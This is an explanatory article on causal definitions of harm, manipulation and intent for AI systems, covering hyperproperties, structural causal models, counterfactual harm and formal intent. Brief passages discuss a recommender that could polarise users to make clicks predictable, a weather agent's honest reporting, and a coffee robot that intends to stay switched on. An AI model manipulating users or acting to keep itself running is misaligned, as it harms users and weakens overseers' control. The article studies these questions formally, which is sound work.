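# Manipulation, intent and harm defined by causal models rather than execution traces

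## Traces, hyperproperties and causal models

Several formal definitions of harm, manipulation and intent in AI systems are causal, meaning that they compare what happened with what would have happened had something been different. Suppose a log records that a shopping assistant recommended a pair of headphones and that the user bought them three minutes later. The user may have opened the app intending to buy that pair, so the log can't establish whether the recommendation caused the purchase, even if it is completely accurate. The full set of logs that the assistant could ever produce can't establish this either. Determining whether the recommendation caused the purchase requires a claim about what this user would have done without it.

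Computer scientists usually specify a system by describing which runs of a program, or which collections of runs, are acceptable. They then check the program against that description. This approach developed separately from causal modeling and uses different mathematics.

### Runs and sets of runs

The standard vocabulary for runs comes from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). An execution trace is a sequence of states that records one run, and a state can hold whatever the modeller cares about, such as inputs, outputs, the time or a message sent. Traces are infinite by convention, so if a run stops, its trace repeats the last state forever. A system is the non-empty set T of all traces it can produce.

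A trace property P is also a set of traces, the acceptable ones. A system satisfies the property when all its runs are acceptable:

T ⊨ P if and only if T ⊆ P.

One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the policy that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. Here P is the set of all traces in which no network write follows a file read. Each trace can be checked on its own, and a single trace outside P shows that the system violates the policy.

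Developers now write rules of this kind for AI agents. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records an agent's run as a list of tool calls, each with its name, arguments, result and position, and checks one list at a time against rules such as "a citation must eventually follow every search". Some checks run before a call executes, so the software can block a forbidden call. To check a rule that something must eventually happen, the software has to wait until the run is over, because an unfinished run can still satisfy the rule.

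Noninterference is a requirement of a different kind. Goguen and Meseguer formulated it in 1982 as a condition on confidentiality: whatever users with high clearances do must make no difference to what users with low clearances see. Clarkson and Schneider render it as a condition on the whole set T. For every trace t in T there must be a trace t′ in T that has no high-clearance inputs and the same low-clearance events as t. (They also require the system to be a deterministic state machine, which plays no part in the argument below.)

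Suppose an auditor has one trace, in which an officer files a secret report and a clerk's screen shows "queue empty". The auditor cannot tell from this trace alone whether it is acceptable, because that depends on whether the system has another run in which the officer files nothing and the clerk's screen shows the same thing.

This follows from the definition of a trace property. If T ⊆ P, then every subset of T is also contained in P, so deleting runs from a system that satisfies a trace property cannot make it violate that property. Suppose a system has exactly two runs, t (the officer files a report) and t′ (the officer files nothing), with the same screen in both. This system meets the condition, but it fails once t′ is deleted. The condition is therefore not a trace property, because P would have to contain t for the first system to pass and exclude t for the second to fail.

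Clarkson and Schneider therefore go up one level. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, in other words a set of acceptable systems, and

T ⊨ H if and only if T ∈ H.

Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, so hyperproperties can express everything that trace properties can. They can also express further requirements, including some that have nothing to do with secrets. For example, "in each run, the mean response time is below one second" is a trace property. Requiring a mean below one second over all runs together is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because a slow run is acceptable if the other runs bring the average down enough.

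Programmers refine a loose specification into a working program by ruling out behaviours, and this can break a hyperproperty that the specification satisfied. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system whose specification lets it print 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A programmer could refine it by making it always print the secret bit. This only removes runs, but the resulting program leaks the secret.

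*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the languages logicians have since developed for such requirements. A central one, HyperLTL, adds the phrases "for every trace" and "there is a trace" to ordinary temporal logic, and the noninterference condition above has that form. Noninterference matters for AI agents too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a probabilistic version of it holds for every program in a small language for building agents on top of language models.

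Clarkson and Schneider point out that any requirement whose truth depends only on a system's set of traces T is a hyperproperty by definition. A requirement is not a hyperproperty only if one system can satisfy it while another with exactly the same traces does not.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model, or SCM, describes the mechanisms that produce the runs. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things, ⟨U, V, F, Pr(U)⟩:

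- U is a set of background variables, the noise, which stand for everything that the model leaves unexplained.
- V is the set of variables that the model does explain.
- F contains one equation for each variable in V, which sets that variable from some of the others and some of the noise.
- Pr(U) is a probability distribution over the noise.

No variable may depend on itself, even indirectly. The equations therefore determine every other variable once the noise takes a particular value u, so all the randomness comes from the noise.

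The equations in a causal model work like assignments in a program, not like equations in algebra. If the equation for B mentions R, then B gets its value from R, but changing B by hand does not change R.

An intervention on a variable X replaces the equation for X and leaves the other equations and the noise distribution unchanged. In the simplest case, the new equation sets X to a constant x, written do(X = x). M denotes the original model and Mₓ the altered one. An intervention can also replace the equation with a new rule instead of a constant. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call this a soft intervention. For instance, the shopping assistant might start to recommend only items under $50.

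The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, defines a counterfactual from these pieces in *Structural counterfactuals* (2013). He writes Yₓ(u) for the value that Y would have had, in the circumstances u, if X had been x. That value is the solution for Y in the altered model Mₓ with the same noise u. Keeping u the same ties the answer to the particular case, with the same user, on the same evening, with the same half-formed plans.

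### A counterfactual in three steps

The headphones example can be modeled with two variables. R is 1 if the assistant recommends the headphones and 0 if it does not, and B is 1 if the user buys them and 0 otherwise. The assistant decides by tossing a fair coin, so R equals one noise variable, the result of the toss. The other noise variable is the kind of user. The probabilities in the table are invented for the example.

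| Kind of user | Probability | Buys after a recommendation | Buys without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| Persuadable | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Uninterested | 0.5 | no | no |

The equation for B follows from the table: B = 1 if the user is determined, or if the user is persuadable and R = 1. In the log, R = 1 and B = 1. We can calculate the probability that this user would have bought the headphones without the recommendation using Pearl's three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

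1. **Infer the noise.** An uninterested user would not have bought, so the log rules that kind out. The other two started with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.4 for determined and 0.6 for persuadable.
2. **Change the equation.** Replace "R copies the coin" with R = 0. This does not contradict the log, because step 1 has already used the fact that R was 1.
3. **Recompute.** With R = 0 only a determined user buys, so B = 1 with probability 0.4.

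There is therefore a 60 percent chance that the purchase would not have happened without the recommendation. A definite answer would require knowing which kind of user this was, which the log does not record.

Skipping the first step gives 0.2, the chance that a user about whom nothing is known would buy without the recommendation. Knowing that this user bought after a recommendation doubles that chance to 0.4.

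The gap can be much wider. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, considers a player who guesses the outcome of a fair coin toss, winning a dollar for a correct guess and losing a dollar for a wrong one. Either guess wins half the time, so an experiment comparing the two would show no difference. Yet a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost.

Pearl also works through an example in which fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, and two independent fair coins decide whether each is present. Lighting a match then produces fire half the time. If there is currently no fire, three of the four equally likely combinations remain possible, and only one of them includes oxygen, so the chance that a match would have started a fire is 1/3. If a single coin makes both present or both absent, lighting a match in an experiment still produces fire half the time. But when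 there is no fire, there is also no oxygen, so the chance that a match would have started one is zero.

All these answers depend on the equations and on exactly how the noise enters them. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, stress that the three steps *define* what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model. They also stress that two models can have the same graph and respond identically to interventions but give different counterfactual answers.

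### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is observation, which he calls association, and covers what we can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as how often users who received a recommendation went on to buy. The second is intervention, which covers what would happen if somebody acted, such as how many users would buy if the assistant recommended the headphones to everyone. The third is the counterfactual, which covers what would have happened if something had been different in a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether a particular buyer would have bought the headphones without the recommendation.

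Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the levels with a made-up drug for which all three give different answers. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it to people with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients in this population have. The drug looks excellent in observational data, where 74 percent of treated patients survive, against 32 percent of the untreated. But an intervention that gave the drug to everybody would lower survival to 25 percent, from the 40 percent expected if nobody took it. The treated patients did well largely because they were already resistant.

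At the counterfactual level, one can ask what would have happened to the untreated patients had they taken the drug. It would have saved about 2 percent of those who died, but roughly 90 percent of those who survived would have died. So the doctors were choosing well, even though treating everyone would have been a disaster, and neither of the first two comparisons shows this.

Pearl's undated note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* explains that experiments do not reach the top level because nobody can take a subject who has had a drug and observe how the same subject does without it. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version, the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that the facts at one level almost never determine the facts at the level above.

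### Causal influence diagrams

Unlike the structural causal models described so far, causal influence diagrams mark which variables are an agent's choices and which are what the agent wants. In the version of Everitt and colleagues, a diagram is a graph of arrows from causes to effects with three kinds of node: chance nodes (which they call structure nodes) for facts about the environment, decision nodes for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes for what it tries to increase. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent can see the variable it comes from when choosing. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows.

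For the shopping assistant, the recommendation R becomes a decision node. The user's browsing history is a chance node with an arrow into R, the purchase B is another chance node, and the seller's commission is the utility.

Adding equations and noise to the diagram gives a structural causal influence model. Every node has an equation except the decision, which gets one when the agent picks a policy, a rule that sets the decision from what the agent observes and possibly some private randomness. An optimal policy maximizes expected total utility. Once the agent has picked a policy, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and the three steps apply as before. The fair coin in the headphones example was such a policy, though a poor one for earning commission.

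Everitt and colleagues use the model to separate two ways a recommender can get clicks. The posts it picks for a user affect how often the user clicks, both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they do not want the system to make later clicks more predictable by feeding the user polarising posts. Nesting one counterfactual inside another separates the two effects. The inner counterfactual gives the opinion the user would have had after some other post. The outer one gives the clicks on the original post with the user's opinion set to that value and the noise unchanged. The hypothetical post then affects the clicks only through the opinion. No run of the recommender has to contain a user who saw one post but holds the opinion that a different post would have produced.

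*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses these diagrams to study whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly. In one example, an AI agent answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. One day the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on, which amounts to an intervention on the wind measurement. The modeller has to choose whether the agent's policy can change in response. If the policy stays fixed, the agent keeps answering that there is no wind. If the agent learns of the fault and is rewarded for being right about the actual weather, it will do better to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

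To cover the second possibility, Friedl and colleagues represent an agent as a policy oracle, which maps each intervention on the environment to the policy the agent would adopt under it. Two weather agents can have different policy oracles even if they follow the same policy while the gauge works.

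## Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Philosophers most often define harm using the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. If a user regrets buying the headphones, the assistant's recommendation did harm only if the user would not have bought them anyway.

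Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. "Had the action not taken place" is vague, because a doctor who withholds one drug may give another or none. They therefore compare the action with one chosen alternative, the default action. The formula also needs a structural causal model and a utility function U for the person affected. Suppose an agent takes action a, and the outcome is y. The context x covers whatever the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. The harm relative to the default action a₀ is

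h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(a₀, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}.

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action could have produced. P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have produced y′, given what actually happened. Pearl's three steps give this probability, with a₀ as the intervention. The "max" sets the difference to zero whenever the default would have been no better. An action's expected harm, before anyone takes it, is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

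### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with an invented disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Under either treatment, 80 percent of patients recover.

The causal model gives each patient three independent traits, which serve as the noise:

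- **Robust** (probability 0.5): the patient recovers without treatment.
- **Resistant** (probability 0.4): treatment 1 has no effect on the patient.
- **Allergic** (probability 0.2): treatment 2 kills the patient.

A patient who takes treatment 1 dies only if resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient who takes treatment 2 dies only if allergic, which also has probability 0.2.

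Let recovery have utility 1 and death utility 0, and let no treatment be the default. Expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have recovered without it. None of the patients who die after treatment 1 are robust, so they would all have died without it, and the harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills allergic patients whether or not they are robust. The robust ones would have recovered without it, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

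The formula also applies once the outcome is known. If a patient has died following treatment 2, we know that the patient was allergic but not whether they were robust, so h = 0.5.

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If only robust patients had the allergy, the harm would be 0.2, and if only non-robust patients had it, the harm would be 0. The recovery rate would be 80 percent in all three cases, so a trial that measures recovery can only put bounds on the harm.

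### Weighing harm against benefit

Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. In any single case the difference from the default is a benefit, a harm or zero, never both a benefit and a harm. Averaging over cases gives what Richens and colleagues call the harm-benefit trade-off (their Theorem 1):

expected utility of a − expected utility of a₀ = expected benefit of a − expected harm of a.

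| | Recovery rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Gain over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

An agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer treatment 1, because it will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for harm and maximize U − λh, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with λ = 2 requires three units of extra benefit for each unit of extra harm. The penalty makes the objective harder to compute. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) shows that data generally do not determine expected utility once harms and benefits carry different weights.

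Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. In another example from *Counterfactual harm*, Alice has invested $80, and her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximizes expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. A risk-averse assistant that penalizes variance never chooses the free $10, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is strong enough. It gives up expected income to avoid market swings that would have happened whatever it did, because those swings count toward the variance. A harm-averse assistant that measures harm against leaving the investment alone never cancels. It still multiplies by 20 if λ is below about 12, and above that it takes the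 $10.

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, that other researchers had fitted to data from randomized trials. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the maximum effect, small gains in effect bring large increases in harm. In the model, lowering the dose enough to lose 2 percent of the greatest effect removes 90 percent of the expected harm, and losing only 0.2 percent removes half of it.

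These savings come from a model, not from observations of patients. The model assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at a dose of zero, so only variation in the response to the drug can produce harm. A trial cannot directly check this assumption because it is counterfactual.

### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

A designer might try to avoid counterfactuals by adjusting the reward, for example by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1. This works as long as the treatments' mechanisms stay the same. If they were swapped, treatment 1 would kill the allergic fifth of patients, and treatment 2 would cure 60 percent and do nothing for the rest. Both recovery rates would still be 80 percent, so the reward would still favour treatment 1, even though it would now be the harmful one.

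Theorem 4 in *Counterfactual harm* generalizes this to factual objectives, which score an action by the expected value of some function J(a, x, y) of the action, context and outcome. Almost all standard machine learning uses them. An action is "strictly harmful" if another action has at least as much expected utility and strictly less expected harm. The theorem requires a context in which the default and two other actions overlap in utility, meaning that the best outcome of each is better for the person than the worst outcome of either of the others. Then, for every factual objective, some change in how outcomes arise makes a strictly harmful policy optimal. Retraining the agent after the change does not help, because the harmful policy scores highest on the objective.

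The proof constructs two environments with identical outcome statistics, in which two options have equal expected utility. The first option does more harm than the second in one environment and less in the other. J has the same expected values in both environments, so if one option has a higher expected J, that option is the more harmful one in one of the environments. If both options have the same expected J, a policy that maximizes J can still choose the more harmful one.

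In the proof, the agent chooses only between these two options, and the theorem needs this restriction. An objective that rewards only the default action is also factual. An agent free to follow it would never be strictly harmful, because the default does no harm relative to itself, but the agent would also never improve on the default. The theorem therefore applies to agents that must choose among actions other than the default, as a doctor does when deciding which treatment to give.

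### Actual causes and backup causes

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern agree that defining harm requires a causal model, but they object to how Richens and colleagues use it. The formula above relies on the but-for test, which says that an action causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the action. This test fails in cases of preemption, where one cause acts first and a backup would otherwise have done the same damage.

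The philosopher Ben Bradley gives an example in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the comparative account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues describe a military version, in which a drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy.

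Their solution uses a definition of actual cause from Halpern's work with Pearl, which they state as a contrast. X = x, rather than x′, is an actual cause of outcome o, rather than o′, if three conditions hold.

1. X = x and the outcome o both happened.
2. Changing X to x′, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, produces o′.
3. X includes nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would meet the first two conditions.

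The variables held fixed in condition 2 are called a contingency. If no variables are held fixed, the condition is the but-for test. In Batman's case, the model includes a variable for whether the cannonball kills him, which can happen only if his heart is still beating. The cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that variable at its actual value and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

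Harm also requires a default utility d, the level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An event harms a person if the actual outcome has utility below d and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. *Strict* harm further requires that the alternative, with nothing else held fixed, would not have led to a worse outcome than the actual one.

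Beckers and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a highway. A crash is 8 seconds away, and the system gives its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. If its only options were to steer into the fence or do nothing, steering harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob claims he would have avoided any injury if the car had alerted him. Adding that option to the model makes the harm strict. The manufacturer and Bob can accept the same definition and still disagree about which options belong in the model.

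Richens and colleagues handle preemption differently. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. They calculate a path-specific harm, which compares Alice's theft with no theft but leaves out the effect of her theft on Eve. Eve did not actually steal the clubs, so she does not steal them in the comparison either. Bob therefore keeps them in the comparison, and Alice's theft counts as harm.

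Richens and colleagues argue that no single formula could handle every such case, and give two stories with the same causal equations as support. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice has no other way to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly. Most people would say Alice harmed Bob in the first story, but some philosophers say she did not in the second. To get these answers, Richens and colleagues use path-specific harm for the theft and total harm, which includes the effect on Eve, for the shooting.

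Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the paths can tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way of choosing. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers already make such choices when they study a treatment's effect along particular paths. That is true, but the two stories have the same equations and differ only in the intuitive verdict, so a modeller cannot use the equations to choose the paths. If the default utility is the same in both stories, the theft and the shooting are both harm but not strict harm under the definition of Beckers and colleagues.

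### Failing to help

The comparative account also has trouble distinguishing harm from a failure to help. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the simplest reading of the account, Batman harmed him.

Both sides avoid this conclusion by choosing a suitable default. Richens and colleagues take giving nothing as the default action, which is what Batman did, so the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at that of having no clubs, and Robin's outcome does not fall below it. Both also allow the answer to change with the circumstances. A shop assistant who withholds clubs that a customer has already paid for harms the customer. A diner who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects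 one.

### Choosing the default

Neither side gives a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question being asked about harm. If guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1 and the doctor does nothing, doing nothing is compared with giving treatment 1. But if a passing stranger with no duty of care does nothing for the same patient, the comparison is with no treatment, so the stranger has done no harm. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can disagree about the default. For example, two people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may be using different default utilities.

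Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default itself can never count as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and a rare allergic reaction leaves the patient much worse off than the illness did. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline and does not have to be the morally right action, so to find out what the drug did to the patient, one should compare it with no drug. This gives the expected answer, but one must already know which comparison to make.

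In a second paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern apply the objection to the two treatments. If the default is to give no treatment, a hospital that turns everyone away harms nobody, even though half of the patients die. They conclude that refusing treatment would rank above treatment 2, which follows if the hospital only minimizes harm. If it instead maximizes U − λh, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so refusing treatment ranks higher only when λ is above 3. However, Richens and colleagues used λ = 100 in the drug study.

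*Quantifying Harm* measures harm by how far the actual utility falls below the lower of two values, the default utility and the utility of the better alternative outcome. It takes recovery as the default for the two treatments and compares each option with every alternative. Treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients, because 20 percent die and four-fifths of those would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20 percent it kills. Giving no treatment harms 46 percent, because half of the patients die and 92 percent of those would have survived at least one of the treatments.

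| | Patients who die | Harmed, with no treatment as default action | Harmed, with recovery as default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The difference between 16 and 20 percent comes entirely from preemption. Four-fifths of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have survived treatment 1, so the but-for test would give 16 percent for both treatments. The other 4 percent of all patients would have died of the disease anyway, and they count as harmed only because treatment 2 killed them first.

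Richens and colleagues object to counting treatment 1 as harmful, because it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would, though some patients would have done better on another treatment. Medical researchers usually compare a drug with a control group, and they would call treatment 1 less effective for those patients rather than harmful.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions, without a fixed default, and counts the people for whom the action that is better on average turns out worse. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) keeps a baseline action but calculates harm from an AI system's internal model of the world, so the result is the harm the system would predict.

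### Counterexamples to the default utility

Richens and colleagues also give counterexamples to the rival definition. In one, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer swims out to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and suppose that the officer had attempted a rescue, the soldier would have lived. The officer's decision is therefore an actual cause of the death.

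The officer's action also counts as harm. The second sharpshooter clearly harmed the soldier, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of death, and the same default applies to the officer. Under the stricter definition, an action is excused only if the alternative would have been worse. Here it would have been equally bad, so the officer's action still counts as harm. Richens and colleagues conclude that causing a bad outcome is necessary but not sufficient for harm.

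The golf clubs example raises a similar problem if Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare to if he were holding a club. Alice, unaware of this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob. A default utility high enough to make the robbery harmful also makes Alice's decision harmful. With default actions, the modeller can set a separate baseline for each person, so that Alice's default is to keep her clubs and Eve's is not to rob anyone.

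A default utility can also hide harm. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him using his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. If the default is also $1, the theft counts as harmless because Bob ends up no worse off than the default. Path-specific harm avoids this by comparing the outcome with one in which Alice doesn't steal but Eve still gives Bob the money.

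The soldier and golf-club examples show why the choice between the two kinds of default matters. A default utility describes how well off a person should be in a situation, so it applies to everyone who acts in that situation. A default action describes what one particular agent should be compared with, which makes it easier to distinguish a robber from a bystander, but someone has to choose each agent's baseline. Richens and colleagues developed their formula for a single agent taking a single action, and cases with several agents need further choices of this kind.

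### Ranking options by harm

Other critics doubt that counterfactual harm should guide decisions at all. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe three hypothetical options for patients with latent tuberculosis. The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

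- **No treatment:** one-sixth die, and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- **Strong antibiotics:** half are cured with side effects, and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- **Weak antibiotics:** one-sixth are cured without side effects, and the rest develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis.

Suppose a doctor switches to a new option whenever it leaves at least as many patients better off as worse off. Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment. Weak antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The doctor would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

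The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients are worse off but not by how much, and because the baseline changes with each comparison. Richens and colleagues' formula measures the size of each loss against one fixed default, so each option gets a single score and ranking the options by score cannot produce a circle.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility compared with standard care. This definition ranks options consistently, and researchers can apply it using ordinary trial results. However, it cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, because they have the same average utility.

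Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the use of counterfactuals in decisions. They prove that preferences that depend on counterfactuals satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, as long as the preferences rank full descriptions of what would happen under every option. The preferences can become circular when they are reduced to a ranking of actual outcomes that depends on which options are available.

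Consistent preferences can still be bad. Koch and colleagues discuss an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which a person must choose between playing Russian roulette with a 1/6 chance of death and playing with a 1/7 chance. Suppose that survival counts only if the other option would have killed the player, and that it counts half as much under the safer option. If the two results are independent, the riskier option scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the safer one scores half of 6/7 × 1/6, or 3/42, so a player who follows this rule would choose the riskier option.

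Koch and colleagues reply that a choice based on the same numbers can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose a judge can release defendants or impose cash bail, and that 5/6 would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would under bail. If each defendant's outcomes under the two options are independent, bail would prevent a rearrest in 14 percent of cases and cause one in 12 percent. A judge who considers it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might reasonably choose release. The axioms permit this weighting in both cases, so the reason for rejecting it in Russian roulette has to come from outside the axioms.

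## Intent as a reason for choosing an action

A surgeon whose patient dies during an operation may have harmed the patient without meaning to. The definitions of harm above compare outcomes for the person affected, so they leave out the surgeon's reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent by comparing the agent's own options. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had it been certain to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would be just as happy not to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

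Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If Bob were sure to get the money even without a fire, he would be just as happy to leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the payout. If the car were sure to be destroyed even without a fire, he would still want the fire for the money, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

Lawyers call this direct intent. Indirect, or oblique, intent covers side effects that the agent did not want but that were almost certain to follow. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) formalizes it with the example of someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it. The bomber intends the passengers' deaths only obliquely, as an almost certain side effect. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, so an AI system that foresees serious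 damage and goes ahead anyway does not intend the damage under their definition.

In another example, a robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving with surgery and none without it, and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would also have led to death and was still a worse choice than operating. If the patient had lived, the robot would have intended that outcome, because it would have had no reason to operate if the patient were sure to survive without surgery.

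The test also covers steps toward a goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and stay switched on until it finishes. If any one of these steps were sure to happen anyway, a plan that skipped it would be just as good. The robot therefore intends each step, including staying switched on, although nobody gave it that goal.

Intent depends on what the agent believes. In a story from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not know this, so in his own model of the world, hitting the pedestrian achieves nothing he wants, and he does not intend it.

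### The formal definition

Ward and colleagues state the definition in a structural causal influence model that represents the agent's beliefs. A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to the noise. The agent follows a policy π, and the *reference set* contains policies it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of some variables O in a setting u if there are a set of variables Y that includes O, a set of settings for each variable in Y, and a reference policy ρ that meet three conditions:

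1. The setting u is among the chosen settings of every variable in O.
2. Expected utility under π ≤ expected utility under ρ, when each variable in Y is fixed in its chosen settings at the value it would have had under π.
3. No smaller choice of variables or settings meets condition 2.

Condition 2 is the informal test. The intervention that guarantees the outcome applies only in the chosen settings, and in all other settings the variable keeps its ordinary equation.

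The headphones example shows why the settings matter. Suppose the assistant now recommends the headphones to everyone and earns a commission of 1 on each sale. The only reference policy is never to recommend them. Determined users (20 percent) buy either way, and persuadable users (30 percent) buy only after a recommendation. The assistant earns an average of 0.5 per user, compared with 0.2 under the reference policy. If we guarantee the purchases of persuadable users, the reference policy also earns 0.5, which meets condition 2. Guaranteeing the purchases of determined users as well would change nothing, so condition 3 excludes those users.

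The assistant therefore intends only the purchases of persuadable users. There is a 60 percent chance that a logged sale depended on the recommendation, so there is also a 60 percent chance that the assistant intended it.

The larger set Y allows for agents with several reasons for an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating leaves her 7 better off. If she kept her money and got one benefit anyway, she would gain only 4, so no single benefit meets condition 2. Any two would give her 8, so a pair does meet it. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she does not care about. Adding the newsletter to a pair makes no difference, so condition 3 excludes it.

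### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Formal accounts of intent that could apply to an AI system are rare, as Ashton observed in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that proposes a quantitative measure of intention, still describes a formal definition as an open problem. Ward and colleagues based their definition on the one Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gave in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018).

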